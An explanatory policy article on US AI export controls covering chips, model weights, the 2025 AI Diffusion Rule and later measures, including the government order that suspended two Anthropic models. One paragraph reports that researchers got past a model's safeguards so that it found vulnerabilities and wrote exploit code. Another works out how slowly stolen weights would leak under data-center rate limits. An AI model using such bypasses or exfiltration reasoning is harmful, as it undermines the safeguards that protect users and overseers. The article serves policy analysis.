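# Multi-lever AI control regimes: combining limits on chips, model weights, data and personnel

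## Chips, weights, data and people: what can be controlled and how

A multi-lever AI control regime is a set of government restrictions on two or more of the inputs to advanced artificial intelligence, with a shared aim, usually to slow a rival country or decide who gets access. The inputs are specialized computer chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. A government can also restrict the trained model that results. Each thing a government restricts is a lever. Since October 2022 the United States has relied mostly on one lever, chips. Whether other levers would improve on that depends first on how the inputs differ.

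### What goes into a model

Modern AI systems learn from examples. Developers design a neural network, a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and run a training algorithm that works through the examples and gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs improve. A language model, for instance, is trained to predict the next word in a text. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats data, algorithms and computing power (or "compute") as the three technical inputs. The data are the examples, the algorithms are the code that defines the network and how it learns, and the compute comes from chips, which do the arithmetic. Skilled people produce all three inputs and run the training.

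After the main training run, developers refine the model, for example with human feedback, which typically takes far less compute. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has this file, including a thief, can run the model without paying to train it. The leading models train on tens of thousands of chips, but running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

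Chips became the favored lever partly because developers kept buying more of them. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending on ever larger clusters.

### How well a government can hold each input back

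Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs and the finished model on four properties. Detectability is whether an outsider can tell that someone has the input or model. Excludability is whether its holder can keep others from using it. Quantifiability is whether anyone can measure how much of it there is, and supply concentration is whether it comes from few sources. The table gives their ratings and adds a column for the form each input takes.

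| | Form | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (compute) | Physical goods | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Copyable files | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Code and ideas | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Knowledge in people's heads | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model (weights) | One copyable file | Low | Medium | Low | High |

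These are expert judgments from early 2024, not measurements, but concrete facts support them. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *Beyond Chips*, a 2026 overview from the American Action Forum think tank that draws on Stanford's AI Index, credits US firms with 96 percent of global AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia alone with 67 percent. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that capacity one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else.

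Chip use is still hard to monitor. An owner can put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite photographs do not show which programs run there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chip export controls rely on authorities being able to verify who is using a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Much of the strength of chip controls also depends on the concentration of chip manufacturing, which Ansari expects to erode.

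Data and algorithms are hard to control because of what researchers call the copy problem. Once someone has downloaded a paper or a dataset, deleting the original does not remove the copy. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Keeping data and algorithms secret before publication works better, and Sastry and colleagues expected the leading AI companies to disclose less about their algorithms than they once had. But this secrecy is voluntary, and a hacker or a departing employee can break it.

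Like a chip, an engineer can be used by only one laboratory at a time, but the engineer's knowledge, like an algorithm, can pass to new colleagues without the former employer losing it. Governments can count visas but cannot measure skill with any confidence, since proxies such as citation counts vary by field and favor older researchers. Privacy and freedom of association also limit what a government may do to control where people work and what they think about, and Sastry and colleagues consider those limits right.

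Model weights combine the features that make other inputs easiest and hardest to control. Only a few organizations can produce a leading model, so a government knows which ones to inspect. But the weights are a file, so a thief who copies them once has the entire model and can send it to others, while someone who smuggles a thousand chips gets only those chips. Chip controls can therefore fail by degrees, while a control on a particular model's weights tends to hold or fail completely.

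### The tools of US export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers most of the relevant law. Its Export Administration Regulations cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. BIS controls these items mainly through licensing. An exporter must apply for a license before shipping a controlled item, and BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

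The simplest trigger for a license is the destination. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists items by technical characteristics, specifies the countries for which each needs a license, and sets whether applications are presumed to be approved or denied. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for China, Macau and other places subject to a US arms embargo. It also required licenses for a wider group of countries from which chips might be re-exported, but presumed approval. The same country groups still determined where Nvidia's H200 chip needed a license in 2026, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

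Other triggers depend on what the buyer will do with an item or who the buyer is. The GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by Congress's audit office, gives the example of items that need a license because they will be used in supercomputers in China. The Entity List names particular foreign companies and people who face extra license requirements. A headquarters test has also applied since November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that a company whose ultimate parent is based in China needs a license for advanced chips even if the company itself operates elsewhere. Without that test, a Chinese firm could order through a foreign subsidiary and face only the rules for the subsidiary's location.

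Most chip factories are in Asia, so US export controls would reach few chips if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can also fall under US controls if its manufacturer used specified US technology or software, or used a plant (or a major component of one) that is itself the direct product of such technology. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any firm using US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

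Under the validated end-user program, BIS approves a foreign buyer in advance, and exporters can then ship designated items to that buyer without a license for each shipment. This reduces paperwork, but it makes the control depend heavily on the initial approval and on later reviews of it. AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, stayed on the approved list until December 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the next administration scrapped, applied the same idea to data centers.

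The main tool for controlling knowledge is the deemed export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance defines a deemed export as the sharing or release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. An engineer on a work visa who opens a controlled file in a California office may therefore be receiving an export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens. It also covers only listed technology, and most university work falls outside it, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* page. The rule restricts what a company may show a person but does much less to control what that person already knows.

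BIS can act faster than it can write these rules by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The letter privately notifies the company of an unacceptable risk, such as diversion, and itself creates a license requirement for the recipient. BIS has used such letters increasingly in recent years, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Nvidia and its competitor AMD received individual notices about certain chips weeks before the October 2022 rule (McPherson, 2022, *BIS "Individual" Notice Impose New Export Licensing Requirement on Certain NVIDIA Chips*). A year later, the government told Nvidia that new restrictions on some of its chips applied immediately, although the published rule allowed until November 17 (Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

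Finally, the rules need a unit of measurement, and chips have one, while data, algorithms and talent have nothing comparable. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800 that the October 2023 rule set for data-center chips. TPP can be added up across chips, so it can also be used to set quotas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), introduced with the Diffusion Rule, let a single recipient take 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 5,400 A100s.

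### The baseline: chip controls from 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment, and required US persons to obtain licenses before supporting certain advanced chip production there. The chip threshold depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold China the modified A800 and H800. BIS concluded that such chips still allowed AI training close to the cutting edge, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In October 2023 BIS replaced the threshold with one based on processing performance, extended the license requirement to more countries and added the headquarters test. Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell under the new limits. In December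 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, to the controls, widened the foreign direct product rule again and put 140 more Chinese entities on the Entity List.

That is the "chips alone" regime, the baseline for judging any combination of controls. The label is slightly loose, because the regime also covers machine tools and memory, and its US-persons provision restricts people. But every part of it serves to deny China computing power. None of these rules restricted model weights or training data, or targeted the researchers who build AI models.

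### What "outperform" could mean

People often use different measures to compare control regimes, and a combination of controls can do well on one measure but badly on another. Four measures are worth distinguishing.

Delay is how much later a country reaches an AI capability with the controls than it would have without them. The American Action Forum argues that slowing China is realistic but stopping it is not, and points to the West's Cold War export controls, which delayed adversaries' acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. Nobody can observe when a country would have reached a capability without the controls, so every figure for delay rests on an estimate of that date.

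Leakage is the amount of a restricted input that arrives anyway, through smuggling, front companies or theft. CSIS estimated that China already had about 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips around the time of the October 2023 update. The H800 does not belong in that count because Nvidia sold it legally, so its sales reflect the limits BIS had set rather than how well BIS enforced them. Stockpiling is harder to classify. The September 2025 version of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that BIS's slow rulemaking can warn buyers of coming restrictions, which gives Chinese firms time to buy legally before the rules take effect. Less leakage does not guarantee more delay, because developers who learn to do more with fewer chips can keep pace even as smuggling falls.

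Dependence on one control is a measure of how much of a regime's effect would be lost if that control failed. Suppose that two regimes each produce twelve months of delay. If the chip controls were lifted, one regime would lose all twelve months, while the other would keep five through its restrictions on weights and personnel. Comparing only the original delay would miss this difference. A multi-lever regime has its most obvious advantage on this measure, though only if its levers do not all fail for the same reason.

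The last measure is the total burden of achieving the same delay, including compliance work, lost sales, officials' time and friction with allies. The October 2022 rule alone drew complaints that it covered tens of millions of components, software items and technologies, each needing some kind of check, and that companies unsure of its meaning would block legitimate trade to be safe. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of specialists could understand the rule, but it still simplified the chip provisions. In its 2024 review, GAO found that companies still cited unclear rules, and it counted six other US agencies working with BIS on the controls. Each new lever adds its own definitions, license applications and inspectors. A finance ministry could reasonably consider a regime a failure if it tripled the burden to extend a twelve-month delay to thirteen months, even though it would outperform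 chip controls on delay.

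## An integrated regime: the US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US export rule to cover model weights as well as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote it because it thought that controls aimed mainly at China had left gaps. The rule's text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS considered the risk of diversion greater for weights than for chips. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes how Chinese companies could also rent time on advanced chips in foreign data centers without any chip entering China.

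BIS responded with controls on chips and model weights, and with security standards for the buildings that house them. It left algorithms mostly uncontrolled, reasoning that the designs of leading models are often public and that reverse-engineering a design may be much easier than training new weights. The rule does not list training data as a controlled item.

### Chips: a license for everywhere, then exceptions

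Under the earlier rules, an exporter needed a license for advanced chips only if the destination or the buyer was on a list. The Diffusion Rule required a license for every destination, then relaxed the requirement to very different degrees for three groups of countries.

Eighteen allies, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany, kept almost free access. A company located and headquartered within this group needed no license, but it had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent such companies enough computing power to train a controlled model. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country got a cap. Gibson Dunn points out that this middle group included Israel, Singapore and members of NATO and the European Union.

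BIS set the caps in TPP, the measure of chip performance described earlier. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The default cap of 790 million TPP therefore equals about 50,000 H100s. The operative text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets the same cap for every capped country, so India had the same allocation as Malta.

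| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | Any one buyer outside the embargoed countries | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| Country cap | All licensed buyers in a capped country together | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Raised country cap | The same buyers, if their government signed an agreement with Washington | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
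| National validated end user | One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company based in the United States or a listed ally | None, but limits on where the chips may go | No fixed number |

The caps applied to installed chips, not chips per year, and excluded small orders and anything exported before 2025. After a country reached its cap, BIS would deny further applications.

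The limits in the last row applied to each company's own computing power. A universal validated end user could install no more than 25 percent of its total in capped countries and no more than 7 percent in any one of them, and a US company had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could place up to 250,000 across all the capped countries and at most 70,000 in any one of them, which is more than that country's entire default cap. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export regulations for a requirement about where a company locates its computing power. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule was meant to keep the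 infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries.

### Weights: control 4E091

Chip limits do not restrict the export of a model that has already been trained, so BIS created a new entry on its control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Exporting these weights to any country required a license, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its parent company was headquartered outside the United States and the eighteen allies. However, companies from these nineteen countries could store controlled weights without a license in any country not under an arms embargo if the facility met the security standards.

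A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to model weights produced abroad on US-controlled chips. The US could thus use its control over chips to claim authority over the models that foreign laboratories trained on them. Since nearly all advanced chips are made with some American technology, Gibson Dunn concluded that few closed models of this size anywhere would have escaped the rule. But foreign developers might not have noticed the claim, let alone applied for licenses, and the firm doubted that BIS could enforce such rules abroad.

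The control had two exemptions. Published weights were exempt, in line with BIS's general practice of not licensing published material. The second exemption automatically raised the threshold above 10^26 operations as open-weight models improved. For example, if the best open-weight model performed as well as a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less than that were also exempt. Performance was compared using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and a developer could classify its own model or ask BIS for confirmation. The reasoning behind the second exemption is sound up to a point, because withholding a closed model from a buyer achieves little when the buyer can download something equally good.

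When a company downloaded an open model, improved it and kept the result private, the rule controlled the new model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

BIS also left customers free to use even the most capable models through apps and programming interfaces, because it wanted to control where the weights were. This kept most of the commercial benefit of American AI available worldwide. However, it did not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers without needing a copy of its weights.

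### Security as the price of chips

A company in a capped country that wanted more than a share of the national allocation had to become a validated end user. To qualify, it had to meet the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines for data centers, set out in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. Meeting them meant that a commercial cloud company had to run its site to standards close to a defense contractor's.

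BIS would first examine the company's ownership for influence from China or other embargoed countries, using criteria from the manual that governs US contractors with access to classified information. The company could have no ties to those countries' military or intelligence services, including joint research. It had to report stakes and loans from those countries' investors, except for very small holdings in companies listed on an allied stock exchange. It also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or high-end networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers. This condition protected the site from tampered hardware and took a customer away from China's chip industry.

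The building had to meet requirements associated with FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding security standard for unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The server area could have no windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm that would bring a response within fifteen minutes. Operators had to document the chain of custody for incoming chips and have a verifiable procedure for disposing of old ones. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could show that the chips had stayed in the approved country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

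The guidelines also required companies to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through every interface that touched them. Any interface fast enough to leak the whole file within six months had to be narrow and closely reviewed. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. An intruder who stayed below it would need at least six months undetected to copy the complete model. The same guidelines placed companies' secret training techniques in the highest security category, which was the only real protection the rule gave to algorithms.

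Vetting covered everyone with access to the data center or its systems. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country were to be ineligible for unescorted access, while former employees of companies based there faced further checks for continuing ties. The company also had to run a program against insider threats. The rule was far more relaxed for AI laboratories, exempting permanent employees of US and allied companies from the deemed export requirement for weights, so foreign engineers among them could work with a controlled model without a license. In regulating people, BIS focused mainly on the risk they posed to data centers, and hardly at all on the knowledge they carried about how to train a model.

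The security conditions had force because companies wanted American chips. A company that broke them could lose its validated status in one country or worldwide, and its chip allocation with it. Several parts of the rule therefore depended on demand for those chips. If a capped country could have bought comparable chips from a supplier outside US jurisdiction, its companies would have had no reason to accept the guards, audits and ownership reviews, and the US government would have had no claim on models trained with those chips. Only the license requirement for American developers' own weights would have been unaffected.

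### One operator's path through the rule

A hypothetical data center company in Warsaw, owned and run by Poles, would have been based in a country that was not among the eighteen allies, even though Poland is in both NATO and the European Union.

In its first year the company orders 1,500 H100s, or about 24 million TPP, which fits under the small-order exemption. The company certifies that it is within its annual limit, the seller ships the chips directly to it, and BIS receives notice of the shipment. The company needs no license and no special guards, and the order doesn't count against Poland's cap.

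The next year the company wants 20,000 more chips. At 316 million TPP, the order is far over the exemption limit, so the seller applies for a license and attaches the purchase order. BIS presumes approval as long as the order fits within Poland's remaining allocation. The order would use 40 percent of the country's default allocation, which other Polish buyers also draw on. If they have already exhausted it, BIS denies the license, however trustworthy the company is.

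When the company plans a site with 100,000 chips, even the country's entire allocation is too small, so it applies to become a national validated end user. If one firm owns the chips and another operates them, both need approval. Under the guidelines, eligibility also depends on an arrangement between the Polish and US governments, which the company cannot negotiate itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that an approved company's purchases count against its own allocation, not the country's. That allocation would have reached about 270,000 H100s by the end of 2026. In exchange, the company reports its chip inventory twice a year, lists its customers and opens its records and facilities to BIS.

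The Polish company could use the chips to run models for customers, but it needed specific permission to train a model above the 4E091 threshold in Poland. It also could not store such a model's weights in a facility that it both owned and operated, because outside the allied countries the guidelines allowed storage only where a US or allied company was the owner or operator. An American competitor with universal status could host the same weights in Poland. So a Polish company could meet every security standard in the guidelines and install a quarter of a million advanced chips, yet still be unable to hold a copy of the leading American models because of its nationality.

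### How the 10^26 threshold aged

BIS chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's capability. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly double what had been used to train the most advanced models by January 2025, so the control covered no existing model. BIS expected the largest training runs to keep growing several-fold each year, and at that rate the next generation would have exceeded the threshold.

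Many important models fell below the rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Better algorithms had produced much of the improvement that BIS expected from bigger clusters. If the rule had been in force unamended, anyone could have exported the weights of those models without a 4E091 license.

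The damage would have spread beyond the controls on model weights, because the ban on training advanced models in capped countries, the certificate against renting out chips for such training, the warning to cloud providers and the special storage requirements all used the same definition. A model below 10^26 fell outside all of them. The automatic adjustment could only raise the threshold, as open models improved. BIS could have lowered it by amending the rule, but Gibson Dunn expected amendments to raise it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, had raised the underlying problem in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which urged BIS to take account of algorithmic progress and of computing work beyond the main training run.

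The chip caps, which did not use the 10^26 figure, would have held up somewhat better. BIS intended the default allocation to let a capped country develop any model "short of the frontier". At 40 percent of peak speed, a reasonable rate for a well-managed training run, a cluster of 50,000 H100s performs about 2 × 10^19 operations per second and completes 10^26 in about 58 days. One developer with an entire country's cap could therefore have matched the final training run of most 2026 Claude models in two months. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and no single developer would normally get the whole allocation, but the cap still gave less protection than BIS intended. The small-order exemption was safely small by this test, because the same run would take nearly five years on 1,700 chips, the most it allowed.

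### Objections, and what the drafters answered

Critics expected capped countries to resent the rule and act on that resentment. Daniel Castro, vice president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, warned on the day of the announcement that forcing countries to choose between the United States and China could alienate partners and strengthen China's position (ITIF (2025)). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that governments would slowly move away from the United States rather than openly revolt, treating dependence on Washington as a risk to reduce, much as Western governments had come to treat dependence on Beijing.

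The administration argued that the caps would rarely limit purchases. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) pointed out that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell under the 1,700-chip exemption, and that governments could double their caps by aligning their export controls and technology security with those of the United States. This is a good answer for universities and hospitals but a weak one for a government planning a national AI industry, because a few very large orders can account for most of the chips. The offer to double the cap also confirmed part of the complaint, since it required closer alignment with Washington.

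In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the commerce secretary to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would send buyers to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese alternatives (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). In January, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the rule, had been asked whether US controls would speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. He replied, "They're doing what they want to do" (The National, *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms*, 2025). That may well be right about China, which was already building its own chip industry, but it leaves open whether Malaysia or Poland would buy Chinese chips. Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, defended the rule more directly. He argued that the United States and its allies had such a large advantage in computing power that they should be careful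 where they sent it (The National, 2025). On this view, limiting a buyer's computing power can justify losing a sale. The argument gets weaker as Chinese chips improve, because refusing to sell American chips then limits the buyer less.

The exemption for open models gave some developers an incentive to publish their weights. CSIS noted that a foreign developer who trained a large model on American chips could escape the weights control by publishing the model. China could then download the advanced weights that the rule was written to keep from it. BIS made the exemption deliberately, and the White House advertised it, stressing that nothing in the rule inhibited publication. Controlling publication would have brought a much larger fight, but exempting it left a gap that data center security could not close.

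The rule also placed a heavy compliance burden on companies. It filled 41 pages of the Federal Register, and Perkins Coie called its provisions "arguably the most complex export controls" that BIS had ever issued. Nvidia objected that the administration was restricting mainstream computing and putting worldwide progress in health care, farming and manufacturing at risk (TechNewsWorld). BIS had tried to reduce the work for the largest companies. A universal validated end user could build around the world on one authorization, and BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days, but such a company still had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. Smaller companies in capped countries had to choose between a shared quota and the full set of security conditions, with few options in between.

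Unlike Nvidia, Anthropic strongly supported the rule as a way to curb chip smuggling. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Both companies had commercial interests at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the countries that the rule capped, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need those chips.

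### Rescission before the rule took hold

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, or with its data center standards for facilities, AI cybersecurity and staff vetting until January 2026. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement officers not to apply the new requirements and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

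BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of whether it would have stopped smuggling, driven countries toward Chinese suppliers, or delayed anyone's timetable. Supporters and critics alike were forecasting its effects. The rule's design still shows which gaps its drafters saw, how they linked one lever to another, and where a single definition or exemption would have undone several controls at once. CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade regulations, still showed wording from the rule in late August 2026, 15 months after the announcement that it would be dropped.

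## Controls added one at a time: US measures since May 2025

No single rule replaced the Diffusion Rule. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the US government restricted one Nvidia chip and then relented, allowed licensed sales of a much faster one to China, forced one company to withdraw two AI models, drew up an unpublished framework for testing models before release, and regulated the rental of chips in foreign data centers. Only the last measure formally removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

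Controls designed together share definitions and support one another. Under the Diffusion Rule, for instance, a company that broke the security conditions for model weights could lose its supply of chips. Controls added one at a time each have their own trigger, legal basis and threshold. The government can therefore respond to an event within hours, and an outdated definition undermines only one control, whereas the 10^26 threshold would have undermined several. But nobody has to check whether the controls fit together. Responsibility for writing them has also shifted. The commerce secretary signed the order on AI models, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November 2026 rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

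### Chips: from the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the government privately told Nvidia that the H20, its chip for China with a TPP of 2,368, now needed a license. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it reviews exports of advanced chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within these limits. It has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, which is nearly seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than the H100. Exporters still need a license, but BIS now reviews an application case by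 case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

One condition caps the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau at 50 percent of the TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale. The cap therefore rises with US sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could seek licenses to send 500,000 to China, or about 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times the default cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for Poland.

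Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. These promises protect US buyers' supply but do not limit what a Chinese buyer can do with the chips.

Other conditions address use. The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that such users cannot rent them. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia or six other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese laboratory that rented H200s from publishing the weights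 of a model it trained on them.

The Chinese buyer gives most of this evidence to the exporter, which passes it to BIS. BIS reserves the right to check it by any method it considers appropriate. The most concrete check is a test of what the chips can do, which an independent American laboratory runs on a sample from each shipment before the chips leave the United States. The test doesn't show who will use them.

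The new policy also depends on where the chips go. The US considers requests for H200s on the merits if a Chinese company wants them for a data center in Shanghai, but the presumption of denial still applies if the company wants them for a data center in Malaysia.

### A letter that shut down two models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a license to export either model or give any foreign national access to it, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

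Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, considered this a grave threat and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If they were right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to keep this capability from foreign hackers.

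The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert said Commerce had never used this power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

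Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals of any country or occupation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that earlier is-informed letters on chips typically named specific buyers. The statute requires interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the department had taken those steps.

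The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Many people also reach a model indirectly, through office software, coding tools or automated agents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee's request might travel through any of these. Chip controls can use nationality because there are relatively few large buyers, and exporters can check who owns them. Anthropic could not apply the same test at short notice to the individual users of a mass-market service.

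On June 26, Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for more than 100 listed US institutions and for foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

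### Is using a model remotely an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling. The first is model weights, which fit export law most easily. Customers never receive the weights, however, so a control on weights alone would have affected only some of Anthropic's foreign employees. The second is a model's answers, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. The third and broadest is any access to the running model, which is how Anthropic understood the order.

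BIS's past advisory opinions count against the broadest reading. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying code or technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to deemed exports, which require a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code.

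The government's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology, because it allows distillation. But the export rules already deal with a similar case. Showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also rejects the theory about answers, because the letter named the models but no controlled item that their answers might help someone build.

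The critics have the better argument on the regulations' wording. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew it a week later, so there was no order in force for a court to strike down.

### The "voluntary" framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to leading models before release. Officials were to use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the arrangement covered. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

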